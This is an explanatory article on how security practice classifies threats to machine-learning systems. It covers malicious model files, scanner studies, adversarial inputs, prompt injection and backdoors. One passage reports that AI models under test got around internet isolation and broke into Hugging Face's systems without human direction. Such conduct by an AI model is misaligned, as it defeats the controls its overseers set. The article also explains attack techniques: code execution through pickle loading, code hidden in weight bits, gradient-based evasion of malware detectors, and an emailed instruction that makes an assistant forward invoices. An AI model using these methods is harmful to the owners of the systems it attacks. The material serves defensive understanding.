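# Malware, adversarial inputs and attacks on model logic: how security practice classifies threats to machine-learning systems

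## The parts of a machine-learning system and where an attacker can reach them

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes mostly from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to spot fraud, carmakers to read road signs, and mail providers to filter spam. These systems run on ordinary computers, so an attacker can attack them with malware, which is code that runs on a machine without proper authority in order to harm its owner or users. An attacker can also supply an image, a document or a batch of training examples that makes the model's own calculations produce the result he wants, without running any hostile code. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems, and of defences against those attacks.

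It is not always obvious which kind of attack has happened, because a model arrives as a file that can contain code, and text sent to a language model can work much like a program. Classifying such cases requires knowing the parts of the system and who can reach them.

A hypothetical company has two machine-learning systems. One is a classifier that labels each email attachment malicious or clean. The company's engineers downloaded the model from a public repository and trained it further on attachments from their own mail. The other is an assistant built on a language model rented from a provider. It reads employees' mail, answers questions about it and sends replies.

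### From examples to weights

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) explains training with almost the same classifier. The training data are programs, each labelled malicious or benign. The model is a function $h_\theta(x)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers called features, such as a file's length or a count of the system functions it calls, and $\theta$ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A learning algorithm goes through the examples and adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the labels. The engineers then measure accuracy on labelled examples that they kept out of the training.

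That accuracy is an average over typical files. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can score very well and still be badly wrong about inputs that rarely occur in ordinary data, and that an adversary can search for exactly those inputs. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier will do against an attacker.

The most obvious way for an attacker to reach a system during training is through its data, by adding examples or changing existing ones. If the company retrains its classifier every month on attachments that came in by mail, anyone who can send it mail can contribute to the training set. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat the ability to choose the labels as a separate capability. Their taxonomy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published, lists six capabilities that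 matter in an attack on a predictive model such as a classifier: control over the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm and the inputs after deployment, and the ability to query the model. The source code includes third-party libraries, which are often open source and which few users read.

Language models are trained in two steps. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text so that it learns general patterns. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer adjusts the weights further with a smaller, more carefully chosen set. The pre-training text is too long for anyone to read through. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters. Developers scrape much of this text from the web, and some published datasets are only lists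 of web addresses. Someone who buys a domain on such a list can control what the next developer downloads from it.

### From weights to a running program

Besides the weights, the system needs a computational graph, which is the stored list of operations that the model applies to its input, and their order. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, describes the graph as a network of input nodes, nodes that perform operations such as matrix multiplication, and nodes that hold the weights. Changing the graph changes what the model computes, even if the weights stay the same.

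Engineers save all this in a model file. Every such file holds weights, some formats also hold the graph, and some can hold program code. These files are widely shared. In *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017) searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for machine-learning projects that had been active in 2016. Of the 27,123 projects they found, 3,738 (13.8%) used at least one of seven popular pre-trained components. The study is old and counted only those seven components, so it is weak evidence of how common reuse is today. The company in the example also reused a pre-trained component when it downloaded its classifier.

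An attacker who gets hold of the model file, whether at the supplier, in the repository or on the company's own server, can change its weights or rearrange its graph. The host (the computer that loads and runs the model) then executes the same software as before but gets different answers from it. The attacker can also add code for the host to execute; Vassilev and colleagues mention suppliers adding malicious code to a model as one form of supply-chain attack. A checksum, the short fingerprint engineers use to verify that a file is the one they expected, would differ in either case but would not show which change had occurred. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) likewise lists flaws in file formats alongside poisoned data and malicious fine-tuning as ways to exploit the trade in pre-trained models.

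Once loaded, the file depends on the library that reads it, the operating system, the interface through which other programs send requests, and the accounts and passwords that control access. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, stress that all of these remain open to ordinary break-ins and that ordinary security testing is still the right way to examine them. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

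### Inference, and what a language model reads

Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs. The weights stay fixed, and the host computes $h_\theta(x)$ for each input $x$. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. For example, it might output 0.96 malicious and 0.04 clean for an attachment, and the company's mail software would quarantine the attachment because 0.96 is above some threshold.

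At this stage an outsider cannot change the weights, but he can choose the attachment. He controls the raw file but not the features, so any change he makes must still have its effect after the file is converted into features. Papernot and colleagues write that attacks at inference "do not tamper with the targeted model". These attacks either make the model produce an output the attacker chose or collect information about the model, for instance by sending many queries and studying the answers.

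A language model differs from a classifier in both its output and its input. It generates text by predicting one token at a time, so it has no fixed list of possible answers. Its output depends on everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. For the company's assistant, this would include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's question, the emails the software fetched to answer it, and the conversation so far.

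All of that reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a flaw known for decades, in which text that a visitor types into a web form ends up as part of a command to a database. The two problems have a similar cause, but the fix for SQL injection may not carry over, since a database at least has a formal language in which a programmer can mark where the command stops.

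Many applications fetch outside documents into the context window when a user asks a question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. This lets attackers reach the assistant without interacting with it directly. Anyone who sends email to a company can place text in front of its assistant, and there are less obvious routes. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) examines assistants that summarise security logs for analysts. Many fields in these logs contain text supplied by the intruder. If an intruder types a sentence into the username box of a login page, the login fails, but the log records the sentence and the assistant later reads it.

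An agent is a language model that can use tools. The software around it runs a loop in which the model writes a tool request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. The company's assistant is an agent because it can send mail as well as read it. An attacker who influences an agent's text can therefore also influence the actions it takes. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a security assistant that retrieves a document containing planted instructions and, as a result, downgrades a serious incident and fails to pass it on to a human analyst. The attacker does this without stealing a password or exploiting a server. Some agents also keep a memory between conversations, where planted text can stay long after the mail that brought it is gone.

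### Four roles for a model

A model can have four different roles in an attack, and it is easy to run them together.

A machine-learning system can be the target of an attack. For example, an attacker can craft an attachment that a company's classifier lets through, or corrupt the classifier's training data.

A downloaded model file can carry hostile code that runs when the host loads the file. The code attacks the host, and the classifier in the file may still work perfectly.

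A machine-learning model can be the attacker's tool. A fraudster may use a language model to write convincing emails to the company's accountants, while the company's own two systems do nothing unusual. If the model's provider has tried to prevent such uses, the fraudster must first get around the restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues call this aim misuse enablement, and the same model is then both the attacker's target and tool.

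A model can also carry out an attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, without any human directing them to do so.

Malware is hard to distinguish from an attack on a model's logic mainly when the model is a target or a carrier. The test for whether a program is malware is the same whether or not a language model helped write it.

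### What "logic attack" means

There is no standard definition of a logic attack. In research on denial of service (knocking a server offline), *logic attacks* exploit a flaw in the server's software to crash it or slow it down, rather than flooding it with traffic. *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity* (2006) draws this distinction. The cash-machine industry groups "malware and logical attacks" together, and ATM Marketplace's *ATM malware, logical attacks see downward trend in Europe* (2019) includes in that category attacks in which thieves drill holes in the casing to reach the electronics.

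Usage is not much more consistent within machine learning. Papernot and colleagues use "logic corruption" for tampering with the learning algorithm, as distinct from tampering with the data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the same phrase for any deliberate change to a model's parameters or structure, including changes caused by poisoned data. *Logic layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) uses "logic-layer" for instructions that stay in an assistant's memory until some condition triggers them, and that leave the model's weights unchanged. Someone who orders a test for "logic attacks" could therefore get a test for any of these.

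*Model-logic attack* is a working term, not a standard one, for an attack that works through the model's own computation rather than through attacker code run on the host. These attacks fall into two types, depending on what happens to the model.

- Some leave the model unchanged. An adversarial input is an input crafted to make an unchanged model give an output the attacker wants. Prompt injection is text or other content that a language model treats as an instruction although it came from an untrusted source. Queries that only extract information about a model belong in this branch as well.
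- Model-altering attacks change the model itself, through its training data, its weights or its computational graph. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

Two other ways of classifying attacks are similar to asking whether the model has been altered. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks at training from attacks at deployment. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds persistence, and classifies prompt injection as transient and data poisoning and backdoors as persistent. The three divisions usually agree, but there are exceptions. An attacker can alter a model long after training by editing its graph. Inputs submitted at runtime can gradually alter a classifier that keeps learning from live traffic, even though this looks like an attack at inference.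 Instructions stored in an assistant's memory persist without changing the model. Time and persistence both matter to a defender, but asking whether the weights or the graph differ from what they should be gives a clearer division and better indicates the repair needed. An altered model has to be replaced or retrained, while an attack that leaves the model unchanged requires finding and removing the input.

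The older term *logic bomb* sounds similar but means something else. NIST defines it as code that someone intentionally inserts into software to set off a malicious function when specified conditions are met. The host executes this code. Zhang and colleagues use the name for pre-trained components with manipulated parameters, and say in a footnote that they are departing from the common meaning. In both cases, a specific condition triggers the harmful behavior. But the components they describe contain no inserted code to find, only slightly altered parameters, so *backdoor* is the less confusing word.

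A business-logic flaw is a fault in the rules of an application. *Business logic vulnerability*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes it as a way to use the application's legitimate processing flow to harm the organisation. One of its examples is a shop that hands over the product before verifying the transaction. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, a category in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds that these errors are hard to find automatically because they typically involve legitimate use of the application's functions. Prompt injection is similar in that the assistant does only what its permissions allow. But the fault here lies in the computation that leads a language model to follow one sentence and ignore another. Nobody wrote that computation down, whereas people wrote the shop's rule and can rewrite it.

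Both can occur in one incident. Suppose the company lets its assistant send mail to any outside address without an employee's approval, and a stranger emails it an instruction to forward the latest invoices. The permission is a business-logic flaw, and the stranger's text is a model-logic attack. The company can correct the permission the same afternoon without changing the model.

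## Malware, and when a model file is malware

The company with the two systems downloaded its attachment classifier from a public repository. Suppose the file contained code that gave a stranger control of the engineer's machine as soon as she loaded the model. Most people would readily call that malware. It is less clear whether a file is malware if its code only prints a message, or if it contains hostile code that nothing on the host ever runs. The total in any count of malicious models depends on how the people counting classify such cases.

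### Definitions of malware and of a virus

NIST's *Glossary* collects definitions from the institute's publications and warns readers not to treat them as official or preferred. It has about a dozen definitions of malware and its synonym, malicious code. A recurring one is "software or firmware intended to perform an unauthorized process" that will damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Such software is meant to let someone read or change what they should not, or to stop the owner from using the system. Another definition includes programs that merely annoy the victim, and another covers only an entity that "successfully infects a host".

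These wordings combine four conditions in different ways: there is code, it runs, it lacks authorization, and it does harm. The conditions are not equally necessary.

The least controversial condition is that malware must contain code. Every definition of malware mentions software, firmware, a program or something "code-based", and NIST includes hardware only under the separate term "malicious logic". This condition alone excludes an image crafted to fool a classifier, because the image gives the host no instructions.

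It is harder to decide whether code must have run to count as malware. If malware must successfully infect a host, a hostile attachment that nobody has opened is not malware yet, but if it only has to be intended for an unauthorised process, the attachment is malware as soon as its author finishes it. The second definition is more useful because a mail filter has to classify an attachment before anyone opens it. So the condition should be that the code would run in ordinary use of the file, whether or not it has run yet.

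"Authority" can mean technical permission or the owner's agreement to what the code does. When the engineer loads the model, the code in the file runs with all her operating system permissions, but she agreed only to load a classifier. The owner's agreement is the authority that matters. Code that runs without it usually hides what it does, but some doesn't. Ransomware, for example, displays a message saying that it has locked the victim's files.

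Whether software counts as malware depends more on intent to harm than on the harm it does. A faulty update that wipes a disk is not called malware. A demonstration that prints "hacked" on the screen without the user's agreement is harder to classify, because it does no harm. The definition that requires adverse effects on a system would exclude it, but the one that includes annoying the victim might cover it.

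The word *virus* has a narrower meaning that does not depend on harm. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". His example of a harmless virus asks the user's permission, compresses another program to save disk space, and attaches itself to the result so that it can decompress it later. It is a virus because it spreads, even though it has permission and is useful. A model file that gives a stranger access to the engineer's machine without copying itself is malware but not a virus. NIST's definitions list viruses as a kind of malicious code, which fits most real viruses but not Cohen's compression program.

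Malware can therefore still be defined as code meant to run on a computer without proper authority and harm the computer's owner or users, whether or not it has run yet. This includes malware that its author has disguised to get past the company's classifier, whatever the disguise is called.

### Why loading a model can run code

Besides its weights, a trained model in a computer's memory includes layers, settings and labels, each of which is an object that some software library defines. To store or send the model, a program has to turn all this into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Loading the file reverses the process.

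Most machine-learning engineers work in Python, whose own serialisation format is pickle. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* why loading pickle files can be dangerous. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions create a number or a list, while others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. A library may need to call its own function this way to turn stored bytes back into an array of weights. But pickle does not limit which functions a file may name, so an attacker can name one that passes a command to the operating system, which runs it while the file is still loading.

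After that, loading can continue as usual. The attacker does not need to change the weights, so the engineer's accuracy test could give its usual result and would not reveal a problem with the host. The clearest difference between a hostile model file and a model-logic attack is that an attacker using a hostile file does not need the model to compute anything wrong, or even to run.

SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this route by storing only the weights, so the file has no way to name a function for the loader to call. Cohen had described this kind of protection in general terms, pointing out that a system that can only display files cannot spread an infection, whatever the files contain. He argued that data and programs do not differ in themselves, because information "only has meaning in its interpretation". Bytes that are harmless data to one piece of software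 can run as a program in another, so a file is safer when the software that reads it can do less with it.

The drawback of weights-only formats is that they omit the code that defines the model's layers, so someone still has to supply it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, observe that users may import this code, download it or paste it in from elsewhere. Code from a well-known library adds little risk, but a safe weights file does not help much if the code comes from the same stranger as the weights.

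Between these extremes are formats that store a whole model but place some limits on it. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 formats by whether an attacker can put code in them. They rated pickle and its relatives as fully vulnerable, and the formats of TensorFlow and Keras, two common machine-learning libraries, as partly vulnerable. Keras, for example, lets an engineer wrap Python code in a Lambda layer. They rated SafeTensors and several other formats as safe on current knowledge, including that of NumPy, a library for numerical arrays. However, a NumPy file can contain pickled objects, which run if the user has told the loader to accept them, and a later survey found malicious NumPy files.

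TensorFlow's main format stores a computational graph, and the operations that TensorFlow permits in a graph include reading and writing files. An attacker can therefore use only legitimate operations to build a graph that copies a private key and sends it away. The file contains no foreign code, but the graph is itself a list of instructions that the host carries out, so it meets all four conditions for malware. If an attacker rearranges a graph only to change the model's predictions, that is a model-altering attack instead.

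A format with a reputation for security can still be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues examined methods of sharing whole models that their makers advertise as secure, and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run any code the attacker chose. Some of the flaws were in a Keras setting named "safe mode". The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that such names make them feel safer. These results concern formats that restore a complete model and do not show a flaw in SafeTensors.

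Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model, and 21% had only pickle models. Many repositories that have added a SafeTensors version keep the pickle file for older software.

### What surveys of public repositories have found

A scanner can look for hostile code in a model file without running it, typically by searching for functions on a list of dangerous ones. But the same function can be harmless in one model and harmful in another, and no list contains every function an attacker might use. The alternative is to run the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

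*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a system of the latter kind. It identifies the file's format, generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model, then loads the model and runs a prediction. Meanwhile, a monitor in the operating system records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or use the network.

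Loading one model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the machine-learning library and unrelated to the particular file. Ali and Case therefore wrapped the library's loading and prediction functions in code that labels the calls belonging to the model and to any programs it starts. ModelShield then compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of hostile behaviour. A suspicious step generally counts only if a harmful one follows it. For example, reading a file of passwords and then sending out roughly the same number of bytes matches a pattern, but reading the host's network settings and then downloading the model's weights does not.

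Ali and Case ran this on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 to three repositories, Hugging Face (105,000), ModelScope (30,000) and Kaggle (10,000). They confirmed 41 models as malicious, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners that only read the files did worse on these 41: ModelScan caught 12 (29%), PickleScan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%).

That comparison favours ModelShield because it found all 41 models itself. A fairer test was to run the four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and check every alarm by hand. This turned up eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught five. Two of the three it missed crashed the library before their hostile code could run, and the third read a sensitive file and then did nothing else. Eight is a small sample, but the three misses suggest that the true total was higher than 41.

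It is unclear, though, how many of the 41 are malware. In 31 cases, the repository's name contains "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), which suggests that people were testing scanners rather than attacking users. Another model only ran a standard command that creates an empty file. ModelShield had classified that model as benign, but Ali and Case found it by using GPT-5.5 to look through the recorded calls.

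Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 models as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was about 10 kilobytes and contained little besides a command. The command opened a reverse shell, a connection from the host to an outside server that let whoever controlled the server run commands on the host. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. The other model collected information about the host and its users and sent it to several outside addresses.

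All 41 ran something the user had not agreed to, so whether the other 39 count as malware depends mostly on the harm condition. A strict reading would exclude most of them as demonstrations. But a repository's name is weak evidence of its owner's intent, and even the two real-world samples had "test" in their names. Zhao and colleagues encountered the same problem in an earlier survey. One account had published ten models labelled "for research use", with a warning not to download them. The models still connected to outside servers when loaded, so the label would not have protected a user who overlooked the warning.

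That earlier survey used MalHug, a system that Zhao and colleagues ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. MalHug extracts the code from a file and traces how data moves through that code, for instance from a password store to a network connection. Among 705,991 models, it found 91 malicious ones, 76 in pickle or a related format and 15 with Keras Lambda layers. It also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, so a malicious file can come with the training data as well as with the model. Some of the 91, too, were researchers' demonstrations.

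MalHug found about one malicious model in 7,800, against one in 2,560 for the Hugging Face models in the 2026 survey. This difference doesn't show that the problem has tripled, because MalHug covered the whole site, including about 133,000 empty repositories, while Ali and Case used a different method to scan six weeks of new uploads. They later continued their Hugging Face scan until 19 August 2026, covering 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones, a similar rate. Again, they called only two of these real-world malware.

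### Detecting hostile files and restricting what files can do

Requiring malware to be harmful also changes a scanner's measured detection rate. Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 252 benign and 84 malicious pickle models assembled by Kellas and colleagues. It raised no false alarms on the benign files but caught only 47 of the malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run, and 16 of those only printed text. Another contained no hostile code and had been mislabeled as malicious. Excluding these 24 files raises ModelShield's detection rate from 56% to 78% (47 of 60).

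The other 13 misses are more worrying. Nine of these files needed software or an operating system the test machine lacked, and four failed because of missing files or errors in their own code. A file that fails on the test machine may work on somebody else's. An attacker could also write code that waits for a particular date or input, and ModelShield would not detect it unless that condition occurred during its run. Ali and Case accept this limit and recommend using both kinds of scanner, since one that reads the file can sometimes find code that never ran.

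No combination of scanners will find everything. Cohen showed that no procedure can correctly identify every virus, whether it inspects the program or runs it. Suppose someone had a perfect detector. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector classifies it as clean. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if classified as clean and do nothing if classified as a virus. Scanners can still be useful in practice, but their error rates have to be measured.

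Another approach is to restrict what any model file can do, without deciding whether it is malicious. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyzes the source code of a machine-learning library to identify the functions a genuine model from that library needs, then blocks all others while the file loads. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models tested, but it also failed to load 51 of the 252 benign ones, or 20%. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has its own restricted loader with one short list of permitted functions. That loader also blocked all 84 malicious models, but it failed to load 95 of the benign ones.

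Ali and Case used the same test files, so their results and those of Kellas and colleagues fit in one table.

| Tool | What it does | Malicious files caught or blocked (of 84) | Benign files flagged or refused (of 252) | Caught among ModelShield's 41 finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | reads the file | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | reads the file | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | reads the file | 2 | 252 | 33 |
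| ModelAudit | reads the file | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | runs the model | 47 | 0 | 41, by design |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | limits loading | 84 | 95 | not tested |
| PickleBall | limits loading | 84 | 51 | not tested |

Fickling's row shows how much these numbers depend on the files. It could not read the archives in which PyTorch stores its models, so it did very badly on the 336 test files, but it did quite well on the 41, many of which were plain pickles. Ali and Case also tested the scanners on 29 variants that other researchers had published for getting hostile files past scanners. ModelShield flagged all 29, and the best of the four other scanners flagged 19.

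Restricted loading protects only people who leave it on, so it is less safe than it looks in the table. PyTorch's restricted loader rejects models produced by Flair, a library for analysing text, so Flair's maintainers switched the restriction off in their own loading function. Their users again rely on scanners. Kellas and colleagues also warn that, even with the restriction on, an attacker might be able to assemble something harmful from permitted functions, although nobody had observed such an attack when they wrote.

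### How many alarms would be false

Malicious models are rare, and this makes even a good scanner's alarms hard to trust. Let $p$ be the share of models that are malicious, $r$ the share of malicious models that a scanner catches, and $f$ the share of benign models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged model really is malicious is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

In the 2026 survey, $p$ was 41 in 105,000 for Hugging Face. A scanner that caught every malicious model ($r = 1$) and wrongly flagged 1% of the others ($f = 0.01$) would raise about 1,050 false alarms and at most 41 true ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.04%. If only the two samples that Ali and Case call real-world malware are counted as malicious, the scanner would raise about 525 false alarms for each true one at the 1% rate.

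Real scanners have false-alarm rates above 1%. When Ali and Case ran the four file-reading scanners on 10,000 models, the tools together produced 557 false alarms and 8 true ones, or about 70 false alarms for each true one. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, which is encouraging, but 252 is too few to be conclusive. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 1.2% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 252 files, and at that rate it would wrongly flag more than 1,200 of the 105,000 models.

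The burden of a false alarm depends on who receives it. On a site like Hugging Face, every false alarm puts a warning on an honest person's work, and users who see many such warnings will learn to ignore them. Kellas and colleagues describe a flair model with over a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious. They had to go through the file's operations by hand and then read the library's source code to find out that it was harmless. False alarms are easier to handle for the company in the example, which downloads only a few models. If a scanner flags one, the engineer can choose another or look for a SafeTensors version without finding out whether the alarm was right.

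### Hostile code stored in a model's weights

SafeTensors stops a file from calling functions, but it does not restrict which numbers the file contains. A weight is a number with many binary digits, and the last few barely affect its value. Someone could replace those digits throughout a large model with the bytes of a hostile program. The model would give almost the same predictions as before, and the loader would read the file without an error, because every weight would still be a valid number.

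Whether this file is malware depends on which NIST wording is applied. The file does not meet the narrow definition, because it has not infected a host and cannot do so by itself. It does meet the wider one, because its author intends the hidden program for an unauthorised process. Under the condition suggested above, that the code would run in the ordinary use of the file, the file alone is not malware. Even if an engineer uses the model for years, the host will only multiply the hidden bytes as parts of numbers rather than running them as code.

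To do any harm, the attacker needs another program on the host to collect the digits, reassemble the hidden program and run it. That second program is ordinary malware, and the model file stores the code it runs. As in Cohen's remark about interpretation, whether the bytes are data or code depends on the program that reads them. The SafeTensors loader reads them as data and the extracting program uses them as code, so the defender should look for the extracting program.

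A company would want to know that its classifier contained a hidden program, and it would be right to delete the file. But it can do so without calling the file malware, just as it would delete an encrypted archive of attack tools found on a server. The classification matters more for choosing a defence. The file names no functions and loading it triggers nothing unusual, so searching it for dangerous functions or recording system calls while it loads would not reveal the program. Monitoring the host for programs that should not be there would be more useful. Rounding the weights to a shorter number format, which engineers often do to save memory, would also destroy a program stored in the discarded digits.

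Code hidden in a model's weights is easy to confuse with a backdoor, since in both cases an attacker changes the weights and the result is hard to see. A backdoor changes the model's answers to certain inputs and needs no other program, whereas hidden code changes the answers as little as possible and is useless until another program extracts it. An instruction file for an agent is text that also does nothing until it is interpreted, but the language model itself interprets it, and whether such a file is malware is more controversial.

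### Malware that calls a language model

Suppose an employee of the company opens an attachment that installs a small program on her laptop. The program sends a description of the laptop to a provider's language model, asks for commands to find and copy financial documents, and runs whatever the model returns. The program itself contains no commands for stealing files.

The small program in the attachment is already hostile code, even though the model writes the commands only later. Someone intends it for an unauthorised and harmful process, and it runs on the laptop without the employee's agreement. It meets all four conditions before the model has answered. The model's commands are also code as soon as the laptop runs them.

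Malware that gets its commands from a language model works much like older malware that fetches them from a server the attacker controls. One of ModelShield's patterns describes a process that connects to an outside address, receives a command, runs it, and may send back the result. The system calls would look the same if the command came from a language model. However, the commands can be different on every laptop, so a defender who searches for the exact text of known commands will find less. The attacker must also either rely on an account that the model provider can close or bring a model to run on the victim's machine.

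This attack uses the language model as a tool rather than targeting it, so it is malware and not a model-logic attack. If the attacker also had to word the program's request to get around the provider's restrictions, there are two attacks with different victims. The company has to remove a program from a laptop, and the provider has to deal with a model whose restrictions were bypassed.

Malware can also deliver a prompt injection. For example, a program on the laptop could email the company's own assistant instructions to forward the latest invoices. Removing the program would stop its emails, but the assistant would still be vulnerable to the same instructions from anyone else who can email it.

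## Adversarial inputs, including malware built to fool a detector

The company's attachment classifier is meant to stop malware, so anyone who emails malware to its employees has a reason to alter the file until the classifier labels it clean. If the attacker succeeds, the file is both malware and an adversarial input to the classifier.

Much of the early research on adversarial inputs used images. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known cases in which researchers fooled an image classifier without altering the model. In one, minimal changes to a photograph of a panda caused the classifier to label it a gibbon. In the other, stickers on stop signs caused the classifier to identify them as speed limit signs.

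### A formal definition

Suppose a classifier gives the answer $f(x)$ for an input $x$. Let $D$ be the set of changes the attacker is able or willing to make to $x$, and let $T$ be the set of answers that would suit him. An adversarial input is $x + d$, where

$$d \in D, \qquad f(x) \notin T, \qquad f(x+d) \in T.$$

For an image, $D$ is usually the set of changes too small for a person to notice, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. For a road sign, it might be the set of changes someone can make with a few stickers.

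The set $T$ depends on the attacker's aim. Aryal and colleagues list three: any wrong answer, one particular wrong answer, or a less confident right answer. Lowering the classifier's confidence can be enough to get malware past the company's mail software. If the software quarantines attachments that the classifier rates above 0.9, a file whose rating falls from 0.96 to 0.85 reaches the employee, even though the classifier still rates it as probably malicious. $T$ then contains every rating up to 0.9.

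The attacker may have calculated $d$, copied it from someone else or found it by trial and error, but somebody must have crafted the input to fool the classifier. A classifier that misses ordinary malware nobody adapted to it has made an error, but nobody has attacked its logic.

### Why accuracy and noise tests miss these inputs

One of the simplest kinds of classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

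$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{1000}x_{1000} + b.$$

Suppose a linear classifier scores a file on 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and labels the file malicious if the score $s$ is above zero. A malicious attachment scores +0.8, so the classifier blocks it. The attacker then lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the classifier labels the file clean.

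Suppose someone changes every feature by the same amount but tosses a coin for each direction. Most of the changes cancel out, so the score typically moves by $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.001$, or about 0.03, and stays close to +0.8. To get the file past the classifier, the score would have to move about 25 times as far, and the chance of this is below one in $10^{138}$.

In general, the worst set of changes moves the score in proportion to the number of features $n$, while random changes move it in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 features the worst set is about 32 times as effective as random changes, and with a million it is 1,000 times as effective. A model with many inputs can therefore be stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

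An attacker can get any file with a score below 1.0 past this classifier, even though it could have perfect accuracy on ordinary files and block millions of randomly altered copies of the attachment in testing. Neither test includes a search for the worst direction, which a test of resistance to attackers needs. Even with that search, a good result may only mean that the search was poor.

Most modern classifiers are not linear. In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the others, so no feature has a fixed weight. For small changes, though, the network behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are its gradient, a list of how strongly the score responds to each feature at that point. An attacker can calculate the gradient, make a small change in the direction that is worst for the classifier, and repeat. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case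 study of Windows malware, notes that software can automate this kind of optimisation and therefore carry it out on a large scale.

### What the attacker knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights. Against the linear classifier, he reads the signs of its 1,000 weights and knows which way to change each feature. In a black-box attack, he can only submit inputs and see outputs, so he has to find the signs another way.

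If an attacker can query the model and it returns an exact score, he can change one feature at a time and see whether the score goes up or down, which takes 1,001 queries in the linear example. He learns much less from each query if he sees only the label. Someone emailing the company from outside may not even see that, because the mail software may not report whether it delivered his attachment.

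The attacker might instead train a substitute model on similar data, craft an adversarial input against it, and send that input to the real target. This is a transfer attack, and its success depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for 95% of the features. Then 950 of the 1,000 changes lower the target's score and 50 raise it, so the score falls by 0.9 and the file still gets through. If only 80% of the signs match, the score falls by 0.6, to +0.2, and the classifier blocks the file. The attacker could compensate by changing each feature by 0.2 instead of 0.1. He could also train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them, since these are less likely to depend on the quirks of one model.

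Aryal and colleagues consider black-box attacks harder but more realistic, because an attacker is unlikely to know anything about the model's internals. This assumption is less true when the defender uses a public model. The company downloaded its classifier and trained it further, so an attacker who recognises the original already has a good substitute for the company's model.

### Why the size of the change is the wrong limit for files

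Limiting the size of a change to a photograph makes sense because a person should still see the same thing in it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this reason does not apply to malware. A file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, regardless of how it looks to a person. An attacker can alter thousands of bytes in a comment without affecting what the file does, but changing a single byte can ruin the file if, for example, that byte belongs to the header the operating system uses to choose which program opens it.

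The limit on size should therefore give way to the condition that the file still works. Let $z$ be the original file, let $\phi$ be the step that turns a file into features, and let $A(z)$ be the set of files that still open on the victim's computer and do the same harm as $z$. The attacker needs a file $z'$ such that

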